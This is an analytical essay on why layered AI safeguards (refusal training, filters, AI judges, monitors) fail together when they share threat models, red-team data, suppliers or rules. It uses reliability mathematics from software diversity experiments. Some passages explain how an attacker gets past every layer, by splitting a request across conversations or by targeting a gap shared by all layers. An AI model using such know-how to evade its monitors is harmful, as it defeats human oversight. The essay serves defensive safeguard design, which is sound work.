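# Developer and ecosystem monoculture as a common cause of AI safeguard failure

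## How separate safeguards can fail from one cause

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or catch harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. For example, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it, monitor its conversations or actions, and test it before release. When several safeguards protect the same system, each one is called a layer. No layer is fully reliable, so developers stack them, which engineers call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers", so that when one fails the others still work. People usually picture the layers as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, where an accident happens only when the holes line up.

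Safeguards can be different pieces of software and still not be independent, because they can share a threat model, which is a statement of the harms, attackers and failures that a safeguard has to handle. Suppose a company's safety team assumes that an attacker will put a harmful request into a single message. The team trains the model's refusals on single messages, its filter scores messages one at a time, and its testers send single messages before release. Each safeguard may work well on the cases the team had in mind, but a user who spreads the same request over six harmless-looking conversations gets past all of them because the shared threat model did not include this kind of attacker.

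This is a common-cause failure, a term from older safety engineering for the failure of several safeguards from one shared source. According to *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency manual on the control electronics of power plants, such a failure requires the same systematic fault in several components and an event that triggers it. In the example, the fault is the gap in the threat model, and the trigger is the user splitting the request. Until then, the system looks well protected, and tests with the same gap will seem to confirm that it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also looks for a coupling mechanism, meaning whatever carried the cause into each component. It counts components that have not yet failed but would fail on a demand, which for AI safeguards is a single request or situation that the safeguard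 has to handle correctly.

### The arithmetic of two layers

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) there is a complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For two layers the answer is a short formula. If each layer fails on 1% of demands and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and both layers fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general version, which holds whether or not the failures are independent:

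P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second layers fail on a demand, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. Computing ρ involves scoring each layer 1 on a demand where it fails and 0 where it succeeds, then correlating the two columns of scores. A ρ of zero means the failures are independent. A positive ρ means the layers tend to fail on the same demands, and a negative ρ means they tend to fail on different ones.

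The derivation takes two steps, the first of which appears in a proof in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026). For each demand, the product of the two layers' scores is 1 only when both layers fail, so the average of this product is the probability of joint failure. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the probability of joint failure is p₁p₂, its value if the layers failed independently, plus the covariance. The second step writes the covariance as ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, where the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score is √(p(1−p)).

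With p₁ = p₂ = 0.01 the first term is 0.0001 and the square root is 0.0099. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.00297, for a total of 0.00307. Both layers now fail on about 1 demand in 326. Other correlations, with the same two layers, give these results:

| Correlation ρ | Both layers fail on | Share of the first layer's failures that the second layer stops | Joint failures relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
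| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 89% | 10.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 326 | 69% | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 198 | 50% | 50.5 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many would call weak, makes joint failure eleven times as common, yet the second layer still stops most of what the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the general point that positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't remove it, as long as the second layer blocks anything that the first lets through. A developer with a ρ of 0.3 may therefore be right to pay for the second layer, but would be wrong to tell a regulator that the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, which is the rate for independent layers.

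The last column of the table is the dependency factor, D, the ratio of actual joint failures to those expected under independence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, defines it for programs that separate teams write to do the same job, and reports measured values both well above and well below 1. For the same positive correlation, ρ, assuming independence understates joint failures by a larger factor when the individual layers are more reliable. A ρ of 0.3 gives a D of 3.7 if each layer fails on 10% of demands, and 30.7 if each fails on 1%.

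Comparing values of ρ can also be misleading, because ρ can reach 1 only if both layers fail equally often. If one layer fails on 1% of demands and another fails on 10%, the highest possible ρ is about 0.30. At that value, the worse layer fails whenever the better one does, so it adds nothing. In the table, a ρ of 0.3 left more than two-thirds of the benefit in place. The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. In real products the layers often run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites a request changes what the next layer has to classify.

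Real safeguards can miss the same actions far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that approve or block the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. Two AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and return a verdict, each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both did so in 5.2%, a dependency factor of about 4.7. When one judge was paired with a layer of fixed text-matching rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the layers, so this pairing might not do as well against one. Yang also could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from something they share and how much came from actions that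 are hard to judge. Estimates of the portion due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured it.

### Longer stacks

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one alignment technique, a method for keeping AI systems from causing harm, that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the probability with the single technique. Defence in depth therefore reduces risk only to the extent that its layers fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails more often, but under different conditions from the others, can deserve more research effort than a more reliable technique that fails when all the others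 do.

It is hard to establish which safeguards would fail together. In the conference version of their paper, Dung and Mai (2026) rate seven safety techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may not provide safety. One such condition is that judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are all easy to adopt, and they share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training pipeline that all three use. By contrast, debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, shares only one failure mode with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity.

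The ratings are two researchers' judgments, which they call exploratory, and are not based on measured failure rates. Some are questionable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, as not susceptible to deception or to collusion between models, but the accompanying text says both could happen. The arithmetic does not depend on the ratings, but the list of overlaps does, so the list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

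### Four shared origins

The overlap that Dung and Mai describe is mostly in the techniques. Safeguards also have four other kinds of things in common, all in place before anyone trains a model.

If one team writes the threat model for every layer, any threat it leaves out is missing from every layer. Safeguards trained and tested on the same red-team dataset (a collection of harmful or adversarial requests) are likely to be weak on the same cases that the dataset lacks. When many companies depend on a few suppliers, one supplier's fault becomes a fault in all those companies' products. Developers who follow the same rules and share intelligence about the same attacks may all prepare for the listed dangers and neglect the same unlisted ones.

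Red teaming and threat modeling are hard to separate in practice, because red-teamers usually attack what a threat model describes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) makes the point that red teaming covers only the threats and attackers that people imagined at design time. New testers who use the old threat model may therefore add less than their number suggests.

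Many companies rely on suppliers for their safeguards instead of building their own. Some use a moderation API, a content-classification service that they call over the internet. Others run a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or not. Two guard models with different brand names may be adaptations of the same base model, a general model that others turn into products.

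The fourth heading covers practices that people adopt deliberately, for good reasons. Harmonization means making the rules or standards of different bodies alike. Threat intelligence is information that defenders collect about attackers, attack methods and weaknesses. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an American centre through which frontier developers would exchange threat intelligence, so that each could learn of attacks that others had observed. This should improve every safeguard but also make safeguards more alike, and the formula shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose sharing cuts each layer's failure rate from 2% to 1%. If the layers were independent before and end up with a ρ of 0.3, joint failures rise from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 326. If ρ was already 0.3 and rises to 0.5, joint failures fall from 1 in 159 to 1 in 198. Whether sharing helps therefore depends heavily on how independent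 the layers were before.

### Monoculture in one company and across an industry

Monoculture occurs when many safeguards or developers depend on the same ideas, data, suppliers or rules. The word comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy the harvest across a region that grows only one crop. Monoculture can exist within one developer or across the industry, and one does not imply the other. For example, if every company rented its input filter from the same supplier but wrote its own monitor, the filters would fail together across the industry, but each company would still have two layers of different origin.

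Monoculture inside one developer weakens that developer's stack of safeguards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models from one source write the software, defend it and test it, and can all overlook the same defect. This puts at risk the developer's customers and anyone who could be hurt by misuse of its products. Customers can switch to other companies' products, which still work.

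When safeguards across an industry share a flaw, adding or switching providers may not help. A hospital that pays a second company to check the first company's model may get a model that misses the same errors. One attack can succeed against every provider before any of them has time to fix the flaw. If one provider's safeguards wrongly block a user, every other provider's may too. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that automated decision-makers who share training data often fail the same individuals, though sharing a base model did not always have that effect.

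However, variety between companies does not stop an attacker who needs only one permissive model, because they can try them all and use whichever fails. If two developers each fail on 1% of demands, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99% under independence and 1.69% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, so correlation slightly reduces the risk from this kind of attacker. Industry-wide monoculture is harmful when one company's system is supposed to back up another's, or when many simultaneous failures are worse than the same number spread over time.

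The farming analogy has critics too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual objections to monoculture in hiring are weaker than they look. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without work whether firms use one algorithm or many. That argument does not apply to safeguards, because there is no fixed number of harmful requests to let through or of legitimate users to turn away. Hedden and Raghavan grant that when each firm accepts anyone above a set score, a candidate has a better chance with many algorithms than with one. Their point that a fault in a single shared system is easier to find and correct does apply to safeguards. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if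 the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. This can happen without any outside shock comparable to a pest attacking a crop.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much shared origins make AI safeguards fail together. Probability models use a difficulty function to show what follows if some demands are harder than others, but they do not provide the actual difficulty values. Experiments with separate teams count joint failures directly, usually on small programs. Accident reports can trace a real disaster to one assumption, though investigators pick their cases for severity. Studies of documents and datasets show what developers share, but not whether it caused any failures. Measurements on current models show how often errors coincide, but seldom why. Field comparisons of testers and defenders involve real organizations, which differ in many ways at once.

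## Probability models of teams that work apart

Even if two teams build safeguards for the same AI system without ever communicating, the safeguards may not fail independently, so their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Engineers hoped for independent failures when they had separate teams write the same flight-control or reactor program, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), showed that even perfect isolation does not guarantee them.

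### Two teams with the same process

The same team with the same instructions might have written a program with slightly different mistakes, so Eckhardt and Lee treat development as a random draw from all the programs that a given process could produce. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on the demand x.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with a process that can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If the first three programs fail on some demand and the fourth handles it, the difficulty of that demand is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. A different process would produce the four programs with different probabilities, so the same demand could have a higher or lower difficulty.

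If two isolated teams use the same process, each team's program fails on a given demand x with probability θ(x). Because the teams draw their programs separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their failures are independent for a given demand.

In operation, however, nobody knows which demand will come next. Demands arrive with certain frequencies, which engineers call the demand profile, and the overall failure rate is an average over that profile. Writing E for this average, each program fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

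P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The squared average is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the demands that occur are equally hard, which is implausible for any real task. Two isolated teams with the same process should therefore expect more joint failures than independence predicts.

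For AI safeguards, the demands are harmful requests, and a stack fails only when every layer lets the request through. Suppose a process produces layers that fail with probability 0.001 on 90% of requests and 0.1 on the other 10%, which might be requests in languages that the developers tested less. Each layer then fails on 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109 of requests. If the failures of two layers were independent, both would fail on 0.0109² = 0.000119 of requests, about 1 in 8,400. Instead, both fail on 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001, about 1 in 1,000, which is 8.4 times the independent rate.

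The reason is that a request that gets past one team's layer is more likely to be hard. Hard requests make up only 10% of all requests, but 92% of those that team A's layer misses. Team B's layer therefore fails on 9.2% of the requests that team A's layer misses, compared with 1.09% of requests overall. The correlation between the two layers' failures is only about 0.08.

Making every layer more reliable doesn't remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case in which no program failed on nearly 99% of inputs, and even the hardest inputs caused only one program in ten to fail. A single program failed on about two in 10,000 inputs. Majority voting would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumes independence gives five. Eckhardt and Lee invented this distribution of difficulty because no measurements existed.

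### Teams with different processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity, which means requiring the teams to use different methods or assumptions as well as keeping them apart. Each process now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a known demand both programs fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over the demand profile gives

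P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. In the extreme case, every demand has at least one process that never gets it wrong, so the programs never fail together even though both have faults.

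In the example above, if team A's process stays the same but a different 10% of requests is hard for team B, each layer still fails on 1.09% of requests.

| Share of team A's hard requests that are also hard for team B | Both layers fail on | Joint failures relative to independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 999 | 8.4 |
| Half | 1 in 1,958 | 4.3 |
| A tenth | 1 in 8,417 | 1 |
| None | 1 in 48,077 | 0.18 |

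Joint failures fall by a factor of 48 from the top row to the bottom, though neither team improves. The teams' failures are independent when the overlap is one-tenth, as it would be if each team's hard requests were distributed at random. Two teams that find the same requests hard for the same reasons are unlikely to have an overlap close to one-tenth.

It is less clear how often anyone can achieve the negative covariance in the bottom row. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues allow that it may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) provides some evidence that it can happen, applying the same mathematics to finding faults. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven of them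 read the code and 36 ran tests. The share of each group that missed a fault served as an estimate of how hard it was to find by that method.

In one program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed a certain fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. The covariance between the two groups' miss rates was −0.038. One reader and one tester would together miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if their misses were independent and 25.3% for two readers. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, and the mixed pair would miss 19.9%, still fewer than two readers at 23.5%. With only eight faults per program and students doing the work, the sign of the covariance could easily change in another trial. But it is encouraging that the mixed pair did better than two readers in both programs, even though the readers were better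 than the testers on average.

Forcing teams to use different processes does not always reduce joint failures, however. The 2001 review overstates the benefit in claiming that, if individual reliability stays the same, two different processes always give a better expected result than one process used twice. Suppose team B never fails on the easy 90% of requests but fails on 10.9% of the hard ones, which are the same requests that team A finds hard. Its average failure rate is still 1.09%, but the two layers now fail together on 0.00109 of requests, slightly more than the 0.001001 for two teams that both use team A's process. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, make the general point that forcing teams to differ guarantees an improvement only under further conditions.

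### The floor that an omission sets

In the examples so far, every demand had some chance of being caught. But if a shared threat model omits a kind of request, and every layer that developers build from it lets such requests through, then θ(x) = 1 for those requests and none of them will be caught. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an extreme version with emergency cooling pumps. If every pump of a certain type fails under 10% of operating conditions and none fails under the rest, a pair of these pumps fails exactly as often as a single pump.

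Suppose the omitted kind makes up 0.5% of harmful requests and every layer fails on it. Suppose also that each layer independently fails on 1% of the rest. With n layers, the fraction of harmful requests on which all of them fail is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01ⁿ.

| Number of layers | All layers fail on | Rate if each layer's failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 67 |
| 2 | 1 in 196 | 1 in 4,474 |
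| 3 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 299,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

The second layer is worth having because it cuts failures by about two-thirds. But the probability of joint failure stays at or above 0.005 however many more layers the developer adds. Testers who work from the same threat model would measure 1 failure in 10,000 for two layers and 1 in a million for three, and would conclude that the third layer had made the system a hundred times safer.

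To lower the floor, a developer needs a layer that catches some of the omitted requests, even if it is a weak one. A third layer that misses half of all requests, including half of the omitted ones, would reduce the joint failure rate to about 1 in 392. A third layer that misses only 1% of the requests in the threat model, but all of the omitted ones, would leave the rate at 1 in 200.

The floor on the failure rate is higher if the layers vote. A developer might block a request only when most layers object, to avoid turning away legitimate users. Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of voters grows, the failure rate approaches the share of demands on which more than half of all possible programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. If 60% of possible programs get a demand wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that demand more likely. Voting also makes diversity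 harder to manage. Littlewood and Miller found a best way to spread different methods over certain stacks in which one working program is enough, but no simple rule for systems that need two working programs out of three.

### Influences that reach both teams

Real teams are seldom completely isolated. They receive the same corrections to the specification, work to the same deadline, and often test on the same cases. Salako and Strigini call anything of this sort a common influence if it affects both developments and could have turned out differently. Once the demand and the values of all the common influences are fixed, the two programs' failures are independent. Before that, an extra term appears:

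P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov(θ_A,e , θ_B,e)]

Here θ_A,e is the difficulty of a demand for team A when the common influences take the value e. The last covariance is taken over the possible values of e for each demand, and E averages the result over demands. Cov(θ_A, θ_B) therefore measures how much the same demands tend to be hard for both teams, and the last term measures how much the same accidents of development tend to affect both.

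A threat model can be such an influence. Suppose its author has a 1 in 10 chance of omitting the kind of request that makes up 0.5% of the total, and ignore all other failures. If one author writes for both teams, the expected joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.005, or 1 in 2,000. If two authors write separately, each with the same chance of omitting it, the rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 1 in 20,000. But this gain depends on their omissions being independent. If nobody in the field has thought of the attack, both authors will omit it, and separating them won't help. Salako and Strigini make the related point that teams with the same schooling and reference books can have the same blind spots without any contact.

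Contact between teams can also be useful. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft, arguing that isolating teams would restrict the communication engineers need to find mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object that this is a false choice between complete isolation and no diversity. Correcting an error in the specification makes both programs more reliable, but may also spread one person's view of the problem to both teams. Which effect is larger depends on the project. For three kinds of decision, however, Salako and Strigini prove which option has an expected rate of joint failure no higher than the alternative's, without estimating the difficulty functions.

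One of these preference criteria concerns decoupling, which means replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind and quality. If the two teams' processes are statistically identical and the common influences are independent of one another, decoupling any of them cannot make the expected result worse. For a given demand, with the other influences held fixed, teams that receive the same value e have a joint failure probability equal to the average of θ_e², which is the square of the average of θ_e plus the variance of θ_e. When each team receives its own value, the joint failure probability is just the square of the average. This result requires each team's individual failure rate to stay the same, as it does here.

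If the teams' processes differ, a covariance replaces that variance. By Salako and Strigini's criterion, decoupling is then safe if the covariance is zero or positive for every demand and for all values of the other influences. A shared deadline plausibly meets this criterion, since more time should help both teams with every demand. The conditions are easy to break by accident. A manager who buys one of the two programs ready-made removes the shared deadline but also changes the process that produced the program, so the guarantee no longer applies. The same is true for an AI company that replaces its own filter with a supplier's.

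When the covariance is negative, keeping the link is better. Salako and Strigini suggest letting the teams choose their algorithms freely, as long as they don't choose the same one. A similar approach for safeguards might be to show team B the threat model that team A used and ask for a layer that covers the threats missing from that model. Strict isolation would rule this out.

The remaining criterion is about choosing processes. Call them α and β. If two programs from α would make as good a pair, on average, as two programs from β, then one from each makes a pair that is at least as good. The proof is short. A square is never negative, so (θ_α − θ_β)² ≥ 0, and therefore

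θ_αθ_β ≤ ½(θ_α² + θ_β²)

Averaging both sides over demands shows that the mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs. If the unmixed pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and Miller proved this for isolated teams, and Salako and Strigini showed that it still holds when the teams have common influences.

The condition applies to pairs of programs, so it isn't enough for single programs from α and β to be equally reliable. In the example where forced diversity did slightly worse, the individual failure rates were equal, but two layers from team B's process would have failed together on 0.00119 of requests, against 0.001001 for two from team A's. A manager will rarely know either number. Salako and Strigini advise using both processes when there is no reason to think one would produce the better pair.

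### Shared and separate test sets

These models cover test data more fully than any other common influence, and the results carry over to red-team datasets. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) compares two programs tested and fixed using the same test set with two tested and fixed using separate sets. If the teams' processes are alike, sharing a test set adds a variance term to the probability that both programs fail on each demand. The size of this term depends on how much test sets differ in the faults they reveal.

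Take one kind of harmful request, and suppose that half of the red-team sets a company might commission would include examples of it. If a team's set includes them, its layer ends up failing on 1% of such requests. Otherwise the layer fails on 20%. The company could handle this in four ways:

| Testing | Each layer fails on | Both layers fail on |
|---|---|---|
| No red-team set | 20% | 4.0% |
| One set shared by both teams | 10.5% | 2.0% |
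| A separate set for each team | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Two sets, both used by both teams | 5.75% | 1.0% |

Separate test sets nearly halve the joint failures compared with a shared set, and each layer is exactly as good as before. Salako and Strigini recommend this kind of decoupling. A company that instead drops the shared set without replacing it, believing that shared tests are bad for diversity, doubles its joint failures because both layers get worse.

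Testing both layers with both sets works best, though by a small margin. Popov and Littlewood argue for this when test sets take a lot of work to make but little to run, which is probably true of red-team prompts written by hand. When running the tests is most of the work, a separate set for each team makes more sense.

The advantage of pooling holds generally if developers fix every fault that a test reveals and introduce no new ones. Any request that still gets past both layers after each has been tested on both sets would also have got past them if each had been tested only on its own set, so pooling can't add joint failures. But training a model to refuse new cases can change how it responds to others, so assuming that fixes introduce no new faults is riskier for AI safeguards than for ordinary code.

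When teams use different processes, a covariance again replaces the variance. A shared test set could then be better than separate ones, but Popov and Littlewood could not say under what conditions. They also suggest treating a wrong instruction given to all teams as a shared test in reverse, because it makes every program fail on the demands it affects. Such an instruction creates the same kind of floor as an omission from the threat model.

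### Estimates, averages and attackers

The inputs to these models are almost never available. Estimating θ(x) directly would require many programs from the same process, but a real project produces two or three. Knight and Leveson's experiment had 27 programs, but for one small task. Unlike software engineers, AI developers can train the same filter many times from different random starting points and count how many copies fail on each request. This would measure only the variation that comes from training, because all the copies would share the same data and threat model. It could not show how a different team's filter would have failed.

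The results are also averages over all the systems that a process might produce, while a developer has only one. In the example with four possible programs, a random pair fails together on 0.37% of demands on average. But if the teams write the second and third programs, which have identical faults, the pair fails on 0.85%, and if they write the second and fourth, it never fails. The models can help a developer decide how to organize the work, but whoever approves the finished system still needs to test the actual pair. The preference criteria also don't show how large an improvement to expect.

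Average failure rates can also understate the benefit of diversity. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second program halves the average failure rate, but the rate that an assessor can rule out with 99% confidence falls tenfold. This would happen if diversity did little for typical systems but prevented most of the very bad ones. For a developer who worries mainly about an unusually poor safeguard, that may be reason enough to pay for diversity.

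The assumption that fits AI safeguards worst is the fixed demand profile, because attackers look for the requests that safeguards handle worst, whereas nobody selects a reactor's emergencies to defeat its protection system. If an attacker learns which 10% of requests are hard and sends only those, layers built by two teams with the same process will both fail on 1 request in 100, on average, instead of 1 in 1,000. These requests are all equally hard, so the variance in difficulty is zero, and an analyst who examined only the attacker's traffic would find no correlation between the layers' failures, even though the layers were failing together ten times as often as before.

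If the teams' hard requests lie in different places, the attacker can exploit only one layer's weakness at a time and gets past both 1 time in 10,000. Diversity then reduces joint failures by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 48 under the fixed profile. Diversity offers no such protection when both teams have the same gap in their threat models. The floor of 0.005 depended on the omitted requests making up only 0.5% of the total, but an attacker who discovers the gap can send only those requests, and all of them will get through.

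## Experiments in which separate teams built the same system

Probability models explain why isolated teams might fail together, but only experiments can measure how often they do. Since the 1970s, researchers have had several people or teams write the same program from one specification, a document stating what the program must do. Most wanted to test N-version programming, in which a system runs several such programs at once and acts on the majority's answer.

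### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran the best-known of these experiments. They had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each work alone to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any books.

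Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They ran the finished programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results for each input with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its results was wrong or if it crashed. They estimated that these inputs correspond to about 20 years of real use.

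Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. According to a reanalysis of the data in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), about 127 inputs would have caused at least two programs to fail if failures were independent. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

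Programs from Virginia and Irvine shared faults with each other, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the common failures either. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had no failed inputs in common.

Some of the students made the same mistake. For example, one way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to compute the angle at one of them, which must be either 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the second program failed only where the first did.

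Other joint failures came from different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found that apparently unrelated errors caused failures on the same inputs, because certain inputs are awkward for several parts of the solution. Finding no shared bug in two programs therefore doesn't show that they will fail independently. Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor differences in how teams work would do much to prevent correlated failures.

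The choice of task may have made the excess larger. Bishop describes error masking, an effect common in programs that combine many checks with a logical "or". Suppose a condition is true if any one of 50 sets of points passes a test, and a program wrongly rejects one set. Its answer is wrong only when no other set passes. Those inputs are the same for every program, so unrelated mistakes cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop calls the anti-missile task "something of a 'worst case'" for this effect, which could by itself multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred.

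Filters for harmful requests could behave similarly. If a request contains five warning signs, a filter that misreads one of them will probably still block it. If a request contains only one, any layer that misreads that sign may let the request through.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did three of his former students. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they quote the objections and answer them in turn.

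Avizienis argued that a "casual programming process" had produced the shared faults, and that a disciplined one would have removed most of them before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the UCLA group's published method. Their programs were also much more reliable than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, which had an average failure rate of 27%, although Knight and Leveson granted that the UCLA tests may have been unusually hard. Nobody had run a controlled experiment to show that more discipline reduces joint failures.

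The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which very few programs had identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a voting system compares the programs' outputs, and that the UCLA group had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. This answer seems right, because Brilliant and colleagues found that different faults can cause programs to fail together.

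Another objection was that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas UCLA's ran to 64 pages. They replied that much of the extra length described how to do the work. The UCLA specification fixed algorithms and intermediate results, which its designers admitted had made the programs more alike. A detailed specification leaves less to misunderstand but gives each team fewer decisions to make differently.

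Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the definition of joint failure. He argued that if two programs give different wrong answers, a voting system at least does not act on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson said that a system that gives no answer has also failed. The objection hardly matters for AI safeguards, because a filter can miss a harmful request only by letting it through.

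The critics' stronger objection was that the experiment used students and programs of a few hundred lines. But UCLA had also used students and small programs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none. Knight and Leveson had also claimed only that independence failed for this problem. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then found that independence also failed among 20 programs for an aircraft navigation instrument. Bishop reports that in the NASA-led experiment, the average group of three voting programs failed only a quarter as often as a single program.

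### Faults that came from the specification

Knight and Leveson did not think their specification had caused the shared faults, because an earlier team had used and corrected it. In other experiments, the specification was the main cause. At KFK, a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, three teams wrote a program that shuts down a reactor. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of those 12, so the specification accounted for 10 of the 18 faults that remained.

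A likely reason is that testers rely on the same document as the programmers, so their tests will probably omit the same cases. In the KFK experiment, ten faults were common to two of the three programs.

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program under good quality control. When the researchers compared the three programs' outputs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults were in only one program, and two were in two programs. Defective requirements therefore don't always produce the same fault in every program, since people can interpret an unclear sentence differently. When the researchers later repeated the comparison, they found another common fault, caused by an incorrect acceptance test, in programs they had believed to be perfect.

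One possible remedy is to give each team its own specification. Kelly tried something similar, with three specifications in different notations, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three. Bishop is unsure whether teams should routinely use different specifications, because these might not describe the same system. He found better evidence for writing one specification in a more formal notation, which reduced omissions and ambiguities.

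Better communication with the teams also helped prevent specification faults. In UCLA's later experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language, a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they acted on it. The teams still did not talk to each other. Only two of the 93 faults were common faults that came from the specification, one caused by illegible text and the other by a correction that was not acted on. The organizers tightened the procedure for the next experiment, which the University of Iowa ran with the avionics company Rockwell, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The teams in that experiment asked an average of 11 questions each about the specification, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment.

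After two rounds of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 Iowa programs had no known faults. The 12 programs together had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with roughly three in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But the Iowa group had tested its programs far more thoroughly than earlier groups, so the specification and the protocol don't fully explain the lower fault rate.

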